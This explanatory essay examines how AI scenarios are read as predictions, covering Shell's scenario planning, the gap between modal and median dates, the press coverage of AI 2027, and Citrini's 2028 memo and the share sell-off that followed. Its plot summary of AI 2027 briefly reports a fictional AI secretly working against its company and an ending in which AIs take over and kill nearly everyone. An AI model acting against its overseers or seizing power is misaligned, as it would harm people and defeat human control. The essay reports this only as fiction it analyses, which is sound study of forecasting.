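# How readers turn AI scenarios into predictions, and what follows

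## What is the difference between a scenario, a forecast and a point prediction?

A scenario describes one way events could unfold. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often use the form. Five authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025, and in February 2026 the financial research firm Citrini Research published a memo written as if from June 2028. Many readers take the dates in such stories as claims about when the events will happen. Decades earlier, people read the scenarios of oil planners, climate scientists and intelligence analysts in much the same way. The confusion arises partly because people use "prediction" in everyday speech for several different kinds of statement.

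### One event, four statements

Take a single event: an AI company hands all of its AI research over to AI systems.

In a scenario, the company might do this in March 2027, a rival might follow in May, and a government might send inspectors into both by autumn. This is one possible course of events. The writer has not said how likely it is and may think it very unlikely.

A projection is what a model gives if stated assumptions hold, whether or not the person making it believes them. Suppose that AI systems can now finish tasks that take a skilled person one working day, that this length doubles every six months, and that a company can hand over its research to AI systems once they can finish tasks that take a working year. A working year is about 250 days, or about eight doublings from one day, so the handover comes in four years. If the length doubles every three months instead, the handover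 comes in two years.

A forecast gives the probability of an event, or the time when it is likely to happen, such as "there is a 30% chance of a handover by the end of 2027". A point prediction gives a single time with no stated uncertainty, such as "the handover will happen in March 2027".

These statements can fail in different ways. If 2027 ended without a handover, the point prediction would be false. This would not refute the forecast, because the forecaster gave that result a 70% chance. Only a long run of forecasts can show whether this person's 30% events happen about three times in ten. The projection would be wrong only if the arithmetic was wrong, or if every assumption held and the handover still did not happen. The scenario could not be false in this sense, though a critic could still call it incoherent or far-fetched.

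The IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, makes similar distinctions. In its *Annex II Glossary* (2024), projections differ from predictions because they are conditional on assumptions "that may or may not be realised", and scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". The same entry requires a scenario to be plausible, which implies at least a small probability, but a story with a 2% chance can meet that requirement as easily as one with a 60% chance.

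Published writing about AI mixes these statements, sometimes within a page. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) include a projection much like the one above in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They report that the length of task AI agents could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a recent speed-up. Writing early in 2026, they used the same data to project that agents could carry out week-long subprojects by the late 2020s if the longer trend held, or as early as late 2026 or early 2027 if the speed-up persisted.

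They also collect forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive work. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and that all labour would be fully automated by 2116. In early 2026, the community estimate on the forecasting website Metaculus was about 2033, for a question with less demanding criteria. A forecast year therefore means little unless the forecaster specifies the event.

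### From nuclear war to oil

Scenario writing began in military planning. In the late 1940s Herman Kahn, then a young defence analyst at RAND, started telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons, according to strategy+business. Kahn had no record of nuclear wars from which to estimate odds, but a story let officers think a case through. He co-founded the Hudson Institute in 1961 and in the mid-1960s began to turn from strategy to long-term "futurology", according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

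The oil company Shell picked up the method at Hudson. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history that draws on the company's scenario archive, describes how two Shell planners, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, joined a 1967 exercise there that looked ahead to the year 2000. The exercise produced a "standard" world of free trade and harmony, which Shell renamed the Belle Epoque, and a "world of internal contradictions", with protectionism and heavy government control.

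Until then, Shell had planned from six-year forecasts. Wack (1985) argued in *Scenarios* that such forecasts are dangerous because they are so often right. Forecasters assume that tomorrow will resemble today, which usually works but fails to warn a company of the large shifts it most needs to know about. In September 1972, the planners therefore gave Shell's top managers six scenarios in two families. In the A family, a disruption of the oil supply was coming, and the scenarios differed in whether private enterprise, governments or nobody dealt with it. In the B family, there was somehow enough energy for everyone.

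Shell's planners did not believe in the B family of scenarios. They called one of them the "three-miracles" scenario because it needed vast new oil finds in every region at once, producer countries willing to drain their reserves to meet consumers' demand, and no war or accident that would require spare capacity. They wrote it to show managers who expected business as usual what would have to happen for them to be right. Anyone who took it as Shell's prediction would have concluded the opposite of what the planners believed.

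The stated purpose of Shell's kind of scenario planning was to prepare people for several futures. Harvard Business Review wrote in 2013 that it "has never really been about predicting the future". *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) still describes a small set of contrasting, plausible stories that managers can use to test a strategy. Wack wanted to change how managers pictured the world, and the first attempt did poorly by that measure, since no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on it.

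Shell also avoided assigning probabilities to its scenarios in the 1970s and 1980s. *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*, by Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde, explains that the company did so because probabilities presuppose a complete list of outcomes, and nobody can list futures that nobody has imagined. Other schools of scenario planning require probabilities. Shell's objection is strong when applied to whole scenarios but much weaker when applied to the timing of a single event, because "by 2029" and "later or never" cover every possible outcome.

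In practice, though, Shell's scenarios contained a forecast, whatever Shell said about the method. Wack wrote that the A family of scenarios had emerged as the most likely outcome, and by 1973 the planners treated the disruption as certain. *Ghost in a Shell* also casts doubt on the later legend of Shell's foresight.

### Why a story has to pick a date

In the A family of scenarios, the planners put the oil disruption in 1975, but the actual disruption came in the autumn of 1973. They chose 1975 because a story needs a trigger, and the Teheran price agreement between oil companies and producer countries was due for renegotiation that year.

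Wack acknowledged that the planners did not know how soon the disruption would occur or how high prices would go, but said they "knew it would happen". To deal with this uncertainty, they wrote two more "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, and used them to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early.

An author writing about AI is in the same position, but the problem is worse because so many other details depend on the date. If the company in the example hands over its research in March 2027, the author has to give it the chips, rivals and president of March 2027. If the handover moves to 2036, all of these change. "Some time between 2027 and 2045" is a good answer to a question about timing, but no one can write the next scene from it, because who hears the news and what they can do about it depend on the date. An author who is very unsure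 of the date must still choose one, and the scenario then reads as if the author knew it.

### Which date does the author choose?

Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster held the following views about the year of the handover. The figures are invented.

| Year of the handover | Probability | Running total by year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
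| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| Later or never | 45% | 100% |

The mode is the single most likely value. Here it is 2027, provided that no one year in the "later" group holds more than 20% on its own. The median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The running total stands at 45% when 2028 ends and at 55% when 2029 ends, so the median falls in 2029. If someone asks this forecaster "when?", both years are honest answers. (An average is not available, because "never" has no date to put into the sum.)

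If the forecaster writes a story and sets it in 2027, the most likely year for the handover, there is still an 80% chance that the date is wrong. There is a 10% chance that the handover comes earlier and a 70% chance that it comes later or never, so the story's date is probably too early.

The mode is also sensitive to small changes in the forecast. If the forecaster moves six percentage points from 2027 to 2028, those years stand at 14% and 21%, and the most likely year becomes 2028. The median stays in 2029, and the forecaster's view of AI has hardly changed. Nor does the mode show how confident the forecaster is, since someone who put 80% on 2027 might write an identical story.

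Published AGI forecasts are usually medians, including the 2047 and 2033 that Sarma and colleagues report. Half of the probability falls after the median year. A reader who checks the year in a story against a survey's median may be comparing two different quantities, and could see a disagreement where the two authors agree.

### What the author wants the story to do

AI scenarios come in at least three kinds, and the handover could appear in any of them.

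A scenario may be the author's best guess. In that case, the author thinks events will go roughly as described, or at least that no equally detailed story is more likely, and a reader can fairly ask how likely the author thinks the scenario is.

A scenario may instead describe a neglected risk worth imagining. Its author might give a handover in 2027 only a 5% chance and write about it because no government has a plan for it. The IPCC's *Annex I Glossary* covers such cases under "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes", which deserve attention because of the size of their consequences. Sarma and colleagues want planners to treat AGI in this way. Their review advises using AGI forecasts to structure scenarios, not as "point estimates to optimize around", much as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. A critic of such a scenario has to show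 that the danger is negligible or that someone is already dealing with it. Objecting that it probably won't happen is not enough, since the author may already have said so.

The story may instead recommend a course in which the company delays the handover, lets inspectors in and shares the gains, and the author hopes readers will bring this about. According to *Ghost in a Shell*, Shell's planners also came to want scenarios that gave managers a *Lichtbild*, an inner image of the company's future success, and they held up a reinvented Belle Epoque as the world to aim for. The probability of a recommended course depends partly on how many people take the advice, so an author may write about it because that probability is low today.

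One document can be more than one of these. The A family was the future Wack thought most likely, and it was also a warning that Shell took to the governments of the main oil-consuming countries. Readers often can't tell from the text of a story which kind it is, so they have to rely on what the author has said elsewhere, which they may not look up.

### Three separate errors

A reader can be wrong about the kind of scenario, about the date, or about the author's confidence.

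A reader may mistake the kind of claim a text makes, either by taking a warning about a 5% danger for the author's best guess, or by hearing that a best guess is "only a scenario" and concluding that the author doesn't expect anything like it. A reader who gets the kind right can still get the date wrong. In the invented example, the story puts the handover in 2027, and a reader may assume that the author thinks it is as likely as not to happen by then, when the author's year for that is 2029. Even a reader who understands that 2027 is only the author's most likely year may think the author is nearly sure of it, when the author gives it a 20% chance.

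Correcting one of these errors does not correct the others. An author who explains that 2027 was only the most likely year corrects the error about the date, but readers may still believe that "most likely" meant an 80% chance.

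## How did AI 2027 come to be read as a prediction for 2027?

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2027* online on 3 April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, a top-ranked competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. US Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Nine months after publication, newspapers were reporting that Kokotajlo had pushed back his predicted date for the end of humanity.

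### A dated story with two endings

*AI 2027* starts in mid-2025 and follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, in a race with a Chinese rival. Until the end of 2026 each chapter covers about a third of a year. In 2027 the chapters go month by month and the milestones get exact dates. In March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that can do the work of the best human coder, faster and in many copies. By August its AIs can do the same for all AI research. In October a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that OpenBrain's newest AI may be working against the company. By December the company has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

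A committee of company and government representatives must then decide whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, it decides not to, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company spends a few months switching to a safer kind of AI, and humans stay in control. The authors thought the race ending was more likely. In episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland gave several reasons for writing the slowdown ending, including a worry that a single ending would make the team look more confident than it was. The two endings diverge only in the autumn of 2027, so readers can tell from them that the authors were unsure how the story would end, but not how unsure they were about its dates.

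A panel beside the text shows figures for each period, and longer supplements cover computing power, the timeline, the speed of the later stages, the AIs' goals and security. According to Lifland, the computing figures went more or less straight into the story, but the team worked on the timeline forecast later, when changing the story's dates would have taken a lot of work. The forecast mainly served to explain the team's reasoning. But readers who find a timeline forecast attached to a dated story will probably assume that the forecast produced the date.

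The authors also didn't think that every event in the story was likely. Lifland said they tried to give their most likely view on the big questions, such as timing and government involvement, and then filled in details they knew were unlikely. They gave the specific goals that the AIs end up with perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. They also avoided writing down the most likely event for each month, because that makes a story too calm. Lifland's example was a shock with a 3% chance each month. It probably won't happen in any single month, but the chance of getting through two years without it is only about 48% (0.97^24). A two-year story that leaves the shock out is therefore slightly more likely to be wrong than right on that point.

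### Where the authors put their doubts

The authors introduced the scenario on the website as their "best guess". They disclosed in the first footnote that Kokotajlo's median for AGI, the year by which he gave it even odds of arriving, had moved to 2028.

AI 2027 put its longer statements of doubt in boxes that readers could open. In one, it explained that its forecast was much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. The first two years mostly extended existing trends, but in 2027 of the scenario AI starts to speed up AI research, which is far harder to predict. A later box compared guessing the strategy of AIs cleverer than people to guessing the moves of a much stronger chess player.

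The first of these boxes describes how, over the course of 2027, the AIs go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. The authors called this "roughly our median guess" and added that it might plausibly go up to five times slower or faster. They meant the speed of the change once it was under way, but a hurried reader could also easily take the sentence for a median date and conclude that they gave even odds of the change happening by 2027.

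Some readers met the scenario as a PDF rather than on the website. In the foreword to the PDF edition of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) warned that "much of this is guesswork" and called it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. The PDF's opening pages lack the website's footnote on medians, and its footnote 1 is about whether people will let AI agents shop unsupervised.

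Alexander was more candid on launch day in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Its summary is still in the plain future tense: in 2027 coding agents "will finally be good enough" to give AI research a large boost, and an intelligence explosion follows. In the next paragraph, Alexander asked whether the team really thought things would move this fast, answered "Sort of no", and suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is about a four in five chance that events go more slowly. Readers who followed a link straight to the scenario did not see this caveat.

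### Why the story stayed in 2027

In January 2026, Lifland listed the past AGI medians of both main forecasters in a correction, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 since December 2022, and it was still 2027 when work on the first draft of AI 2027 began in January 2024. In February 2025, two months before publication, he announced that it had moved to 2028.

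By then the draft was nearly finished. Alexander explained that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, or most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change". Kokotajlo has similarly said that the team considered moving everything back a year, but that this would have taken considerable work and left the story's implications the same.

Lifland's median was always later than 2027. It was 2038 in January 2024, when work on the first draft began, 2032 by the end of that year, and 2031 by publication. The other authors agreed to base the story's date on Kokotajlo's view, and Lifland told AXRP that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it.

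Forecasts from outside the team also had a gap of several years between mode and median. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, compared the scenario with forecasts on two public forecasting sites, Metaculus and Manifold. It noted that the forecasts on both sites peaked in or at the very end of 2027 and had a median in 2031.

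Some readers still thought the choice of year was wrong. One asked in an online discussion why the story wasn't set in 2029 or 2030, since the two main forecasters had medians of 2028 and 2031. One of the authors replied that any year is fair if it is not at the far edge of the forecast and the authors are open about what it represents. Another participant defended an early date by arguing that people should hear about a serious danger that could arrive much sooner than they expect, even if it probably won't. That is a reasonable purpose for a warning, but the authors had presented the story as their best guess.

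### From "could happen" to a date for the end of the world

The first coverage was fairly careful. Kevin Roose's column for The New York Times, which appeared in Malaysia as The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), called the work "a detailed fictional scenario" about what could happen if AI surpassed humans. Kokotajlo has said he told Roose about his later median and how it differed from the mode. Ross Douthat, who interviewed Kokotajlo on the New York Times podcast Interesting Times, introduced the work as a forecast that "some kind of machine god may be with us" by 2027. The word "may" conveyed some doubt, but listeners could not tell from it whether the chance was 10% or 80%.

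In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that he now put AGI "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". On 22 November the authors added a note to the top of the website to prevent misunderstandings. They wrote that they did not know exactly when AGI would come, that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their medians "were somewhat longer". At the end of December they published a new computer model of AI progress, which gave later dates than the old one.

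The January headlines presented this as a change of schedule. The Guardian's was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". On 7 January, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described Kokotajlo as a "doomsayer" rethinking the timeline for humanity's end. A delay implies an earlier date, so readers who saw only a headline would infer that he had once set one.

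In 2026, the business magazine Inc. published *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*, which opens by stating that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027 and later says that the authors were "going back on their predictions". In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and people die only in one of the two endings, in 2030. Inc. had dated the deaths about three years too early and presented one possible ending as a forecast.

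The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* was much better. It correctly described 2027 as the authors' "most likely year" for AI to automate coding, mentioned that extinction was one possible outcome, and quoted Kokotajlo's remark that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 even at publication. But it then compared 2027 with the new model's dates, the 2030s for automated coding and 2034 for superintelligence. In its bullet-point summary of the article, The Independent dropped the words "most likely year" and wrote that the project had "predicted" these capabilities by 2027.

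### Three complaints

In the correction, the AI Futures Project objected to articles in five publications and sorted the mistakes into three kinds.

The authors' first complaint was that the Guardian, Inc. magazine and the Daily Mirror had implied they were confident of a milestone in 2027. The authors pointed to several places where they had stressed their uncertainty.

They also complained that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared an old mode with a new median, or with the new model's result when every input is set to its median. They accepted part of the blame, writing that the comparison was wrong "but tricky" because they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently.

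The remaining complaint was that the same four newspapers had presented a result based on Lifland's inputs as Kokotajlo's view. The new model's website let visitors choose the inputs but used Lifland's by default. A notice on the site identified these settings as his, but the authors later changed the default to Kokotajlo's to reduce confusion. They listed Inc. only under the first complaint, although its statement that Kokotajlo "forecasts superintelligence will land in 2034" seems to be the same mistake.

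The team had difficulty getting the articles corrected. In a comment under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, it said it had written to each publication's contact address. Only one replied, and it denied any error in its article. Another commenter recommended writing directly to the journalists and their editors.

### How much of the delay was real?

By January 2026, both forecasters had pushed their dates back. The size of the change depends on which figures a journalist compares. The table uses the medians in the correction and, like the correction, treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year.

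| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median with his new median | mid-2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
| The story's year with Kokotajlo's new median | mid-2027 | December 2030 | 3.5 years |
| Lifland's median with Lifland's new median | mid-2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years |
| The story's year with Lifland's new median | mid-2027 | January 2035 | 7.5 years |

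Comparing the old mode with a new median makes Kokotajlo's delay look one year longer and Lifland's four years longer. The mistake is therefore fairly small unless a journalist also confuses the two people, as the authors said four newspapers had done.

The best-known comparison, from 2027 to 2034, makes the delay look like seven years. But on the day the scenario came out, Lifland's median for AGI was already four years later than the story's date, so the same kind of comparison would have shown a four-year "delay" before anyone had changed their mind. The Independent's article gives a better figure, about three years, in the same sentence as the 2034 date.

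The 2034 date is what the model produces when each input is set to its median value, and it was not Lifland's median either. In the previous section's terms, it is a projection, which can differ a good deal from the median of the full forecast. For example, a project might have two stages, each with an independent 60% chance of taking one year and 40% chance of taking five. The median for each stage is one year, so adding the medians gives two years. But there is only a 36% chance that both stages take one year. There is a 48% chance that exactly one takes five years, for a total of six, and a 16% chance that both do, for a total of ten. The median for the whole project is therefore six years.

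This helps explain why Lifland's median for AGI, January 2035, is later than the published 2034 date for superintelligence, a more demanding milestone. The two dates are contradictory if both are read as Lifland's forecast.

The milestones had changed too. The new model tracked an "automated coder", a somewhat easier milestone than the scenario's "superhuman coder". An easier milestone should come sooner, so comparing the old and new coding dates will tend to understate the delay.

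The newspapers were right to report a delay, though they were wrong, or at least careless, about its length. A move of two and a half to three and a half years within nine months is still large, and Kokotajlo himself had said that things were going more slowly.

### Were the readers wrong?

Readers who took *AI 2027* as its authors' best guess about the future were right about what kind of scenario it was. The website opens with "We predict", although that sentence is about the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade and does not mention 2027. A few paragraphs later, the authors wrote "Our goal is predictive accuracy". They said they were "sticking our necks out with concrete predictions" so that people could judge years later who had been right. Shell's planners, by contrast, never asked anyone to judge the accuracy of their "three-miracles" world. *AI 2027* also cites Kokotajlo's successful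 earlier scenario as a reason to take the new one seriously.

It was easy to think, mistakenly, that the AI 2027 authors considered AGI as likely as not by the end of 2027, because the year was in the title and the median was in a footnote. Specialists could work out what the authors really expected. In April 2025, MIRI's reviewer noted that almost nobody on the project expected things to go as fast as depicted. In the discussion of *Thoughts on AI 2027*, the one person the reviewer had named as a possible exception replied that their own median was in the second half of 2028. Most readers don't have a reviewer's patience or know which forecasters to ask. The November 2025 note helped, but it described both Kokotajlo's one extra year and Lifland's four as "somewhat longer".

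Reports that the authors were sure are harder to excuse. On the same page, they called their task "impossible", described the story as "one of many possible futures" and compared it to predicting how a third world war would go. When the January articles appeared, the top of the website had carried a note for about six weeks saying that they did not know when AGI would be built. Even a hasty reading of the text would not suggest that the world ends in April 2027.

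The authors could still have made their level of confidence easier to find. The November note describes 2027 as the modal, or most likely, year but doesn't give its probability. According to the team, every author gave a superhuman coder at least about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and Kokotajlo gave it nearly 50%. Readers would have learned more from those two numbers than from the word "modal", and would have seen that the authors disagreed with one another.

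### The year in the title

Several people in the AI safety community argued afterwards that the reaction was foreseeable. One said readers were always likely to focus on the timeline because Alexander's own announcement had made it so prominent. Another critic had disliked the title from the start, expecting it to damage the authors' credibility once 2027 came, but had not told them because it seemed pointless. Kokotajlo replied that the team had wanted feedback and would probably have picked another title if this critic had objected before the launch. He has also said he did not expect people to make so much of the gap between his mode and his median.

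AI 2027 defends its approach on the grounds that it is concrete. Its website describes claims about the future as often "frustratingly vague", whereas a detailed story lets a critic point to the exact step that seems wrong. Lifland told AXRP that the authors had seen plenty of general talk about AI taking over but almost no attempts to work through how it would happen. A story also feels more pressing than an abstract argument, and more people read it to the end.

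The authors tried for some time to write a slowdown ending in which the world pauses for much longer than a few months, but could not find a version that seemed realistic. From this they learned how much would have to go right between governments if making AI safe takes a long time. They might never have noticed this if they had only said in general terms that a pause would help.

These are good arguments for putting dates inside the story, but much weaker ones for putting a date in the title, since readers could have debated each step just as well under another name. The better defence of the title came from a participant in the later discussion, who said that "AI 2027" summed up the scenario neatly and that no alternative would have drawn as much attention. This may well be true, but readers then focused on the year.

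The team had held a survey to choose the name. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", after his 2021 scenario "What 2026 Looks Like", and his second was "Crunchtime 2027". He said in hindsight that only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been an improvement. Its web address in the survey was superintelligence2027.com.

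## Does the label "not a prediction" work?

*AI 2027* presented its story as a best guess, so readers who took it for a prediction were partly right. Citrini Research was more careful with "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a memo set in June 2028 and published on Sunday 22 February 2026. Its preface, which OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces in full, says "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction." Several news sites still reported the memo as a prediction, and on Monday many of the companies named in it lost 4% or more of their market value.

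### What Citrini wrote

James van Geelen, the firm's founder, developed the idea with his friend Alap Shah, who had asked what would happen if AI did everything its enthusiasts hoped and this hurt the economy. According to the summary in Invezz's *Citrini research*, companies in the story replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI. The workers who lose their jobs spend less, so sales weaken and companies cut more staff. AI agents also compare prices tirelessly, which ruins businesses that depend on customers' inertia, such as delivery apps and card networks. People with excellent credit scores lose the salaries that banks relied on when approving their mortgages. By June 2028, US unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index is 38% below its October 2026 peak.

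Citrini wrote all this as news that had already happened. The unemployment figure is 0.3 points worse than expected, and Zendesk, a real software company, defaults on its loans in September 2027. At the end, Citrini returned to February 2026 and added that it was "certain some of these scenarios won't materialise". Several thousand words of apparent reporting separate this caveat from the one at the start of the memo.

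The label seems to have been sincere. In June 2026, Citrini told subscribers in *Macro Memo* (2026) that it remained "medium-term bullish on the US economy and US equities". A few days after the scenario was published, van Geelen gave it a 10–15% chance, according to a summary of his interview on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026). But the preface gave no probability, and readers could reasonably have guessed 1% or 40%.

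### "Citrini predicts"

The headline on Invezz's summary included "S&P 500 to drop 38% from 2026 highs by June 2028", with no "if" or "could". The "not a prediction" label is also missing from the titles of ForkLog's *Citrini Research Predicts Economic Collapse Due to AI* and IBTimes UK's *Ken Griffin's Citadel Securities Debunks Citrini's Terrifying 2028 AI Doomsday Prediction*.

Some of the writers who used the word "predicts" clearly knew that the memo was hypothetical. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) called the memo "financial fiction" in its opening sentence and later said that Citrini "predicts a bloodbath in private credit". Journalists may use "predicts" partly to avoid repeating "imagines" when they summarise a long scenario.

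Other coverage was more accurate. In Bloomberg's *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade*, Vlastelica and Ford quoted the label and explained that the report used hypothetical scenarios. Invezz published another article with "thought exercise" in the headline, so its readers could have taken the report as a prediction or a thought exercise, depending on which article they read.

Christopher Waller, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, also responded to the memo as a prediction. He said he had not read it "deeply" but added, "I don't think that is going to happen" (Rennison, 2026, *Bleak research report stokes AI debate on Wall Street*). If the 10–15% figure is right, Van Geelen didn't expect the scenario to happen either.

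### What else happened on 23 February?

The S&P 500 fell 1% that Monday. DoorDash, American Express, KKR and Blackstone each fell by at least 6%, and Uber, Mastercard, Visa, Capital One and Apollo by at least 4%. Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) accurately called the memo a thought experiment in its headline, but attributed the sell-off to it with far too much confidence.

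The most striking fall was at IBM, which lost 13% on its worst day since 2000. That morning Anthropic had published a blog post about using its Claude models to modernise programs written in COBOL, an old programming language that runs mainly on IBM's computers. SiliconANGLE's *IBM, DoorDash shares drop as tech selloff continues* (2026) linked the post to IBM's fall and to drops of 6% or more at Accenture and Cognizant, which sell COBOL modernisation services. The Supreme Court had also struck down most of President Trump's tariffs. Trump had responded with new ones, leading the European Union and India to suspend trade talks.

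Investors were already nervous about AI before the memo. On 12 February, ten days earlier, the S&P 500 had fallen 1.6% as investors sold companies they thought AI would hurt, according to Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*. That was a larger fall than on 23 February.

The best evidence that the memo had some effect is the odd mixture of companies that fell. A blog post about COBOL gave investors no reason to sell DoorDash, a food delivery company, but Citrini had singled it out. But Citrini chose companies that looked vulnerable to AI, and such companies might have fallen that Monday without the memo. Some reporters attributed too much to it. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) listed the security companies CrowdStrike and Zscaler, which fell more than 9%, among those the memo had hurt. However, CrowdStrike had also fallen earlier in the month, when Anthropic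 announced a tool that finds security flaws in code.

### An event study that leaves out the memo

Economists would normally approach this question with an event study, which compares how a share price moved around some news with how it would be expected to move, given its usual relationship to a benchmark. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), a paper from University College London, includes an event study that covers these days. Its sample has 31 companies: eight that sell services for old computer systems, sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies that use such systems, and seven software and infrastructure companies that serve as the benchmark.

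From 23 to 25 February, the service companies fell 6.39% relative to the benchmark, and the financial companies fell 2.61%. Over 24 and 25 February alone, the service companies fell 0.92% and the financial companies rose 0.26%. Subtracting the two-day figures from the three-day figures shows that nearly all of the decline came on Monday 23 February, when the service companies fell about 5.5% and the financial companies about 2.9%.

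The paper attributes the pattern to Anthropic's announcements about modernising old code and does not consider the memo. Daily prices couldn't separate their effects anyway, because investors first traded on both on the same day. The benchmark is also a problem because it includes software companies such as Salesforce, Adobe and ServiceNow, and Citrini's story was bad news for them too. If the memo pushed down the whole software sector, this method would subtract that effect from its result.

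The financial companies' fall is harder to explain by COBOL alone because, as the paper points out, cheaper modernisation ought to help a bank that runs on old code. The group includes American Express and Capital One, both of which Citrini had named, so the memo may account for some of the 2.9% fall, though tariffs may too.

A better study would use minute-by-minute prices, since the memo was public before trading opened on Monday and Anthropic's COBOL post came out that morning. It would also compare each company Citrini named with a close competitor that Citrini left out. Until then, it is reasonable to say that the memo probably contributed to the share price declines of delivery, card and private credit companies, that the COBOL post probably explains most of IBM's decline, and that nobody knows how to attribute the rest of the declines.

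### Did the sellers believe the story?

Even if the memo caused all of these falls, they would not show that investors had missed the label. Some people who sold shares on Monday may have believed the crisis was coming, but others could have understood that the memo was a scenario and decided that something like it was a little more likely than they had thought.

A small increase in the probability investors give the scenario is enough to produce a fall of this size. Suppose an investor thinks the S&P 500 would lose 38% of its value in Citrini's scenario and be unaffected otherwise. If this investor raises the scenario's probability from 5% to 8%, the index should fall by about 1.1% (3% × 38%), which is close to what happened. Suppose also that the scenario would destroy two-thirds of the value of a company such as DoorDash. An investor who had never considered the scenario and now gave it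 a 10% chance would pay 6.7% less for the shares, close to DoorDash's actual fall of 6.6%. These inputs are invented, but they show that an investor could accept van Geelen's own odds and still sell.

An investor may also think the story is nonsense and sell because other people will. Michael O'Rourke, a strategist at Jonestrading, complained to Bloomberg that "a literal work of fiction" had sent the market into a tailspin. A trader who foresaw that reaction could make money by selling early and buying back later. The partial recovery on Tuesday, when the S&P 500 rose 0.8% and IBM 3%, fits this explanation, but investors who believed the story may also have changed their minds.

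Investors' public comments suggest that few of them took the memo literally. Allwork.Space (2026) quoted Nick Ferres of Vantage Point Asset Management, who would take it "seriously, not literally". Oninvest reported that Van Geelen told Bloomberg the memo was a starting point for people who were already worried. Finance professors were mostly unsure even about a narrower question, whether an AI productivity boom in services would substantially reduce the share prices of companies with many office workers. In a poll reported in Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*, 10% agreed, 29% disagreed and 61% were uncertain, weighted by the professors' confidence. These sources don't show what the people who sold on Monday were thinking, and sellers with embarrassing reasons probably didn't share them.

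### A rebuttal of a forecast nobody made

The best-known reply, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026), came two days after the memo. Flight, writing for the trading firm Citadel Securities, joked that the path of job losses could apparently be inferred "with significant certainty from a hypothetical scenario posted on Substack". Flight called the scenario hypothetical but still treated it as a claim to certainty.

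But much of the argument counts against a scenario as well as a forecast. Citadel Securities noted that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year, whereas in Citrini's story layoffs start in early 2026. It also argued that new technologies usually spread slowly at first and then level off, and that rapid automation would raise the price of computing power until human workers were cheaper for some tasks. The crisis would require adoption to speed up sharply, AI to replace nearly all labour, governments to do nothing, new investment to absorb almost none of the gains, and computing power to grow without limit. This is a good argument that the scenario is unlikely, but Van Geelen could accept most of it and keep the 10–15% estimate.

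Citadel Securities' more ambitious objection was that the story is incoherent. If output rises, somebody must be buying it, so total demand can't collapse at the same time. An incoherent scenario fails whatever its label. But Citrini's companies spend their savings on AI computing, which counts as investment, and consumption can fall while investment rises. The objection therefore rules out a lasting crisis in which output rises while every kind of spending falls, but not one in which households suffer badly.

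### The Martian broadcast

In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the memo to Orson Welles's radio play of *The War of the Worlds*, which CBS broadcast on 30 October 1938 as a series of news bulletins about a Martian invasion. Krugman wrote that thousands of Americans panicked even though the programme included occasional reminders that it was a drama. He suggested that listeners in 1938 and investors in 2026 were already anxious.

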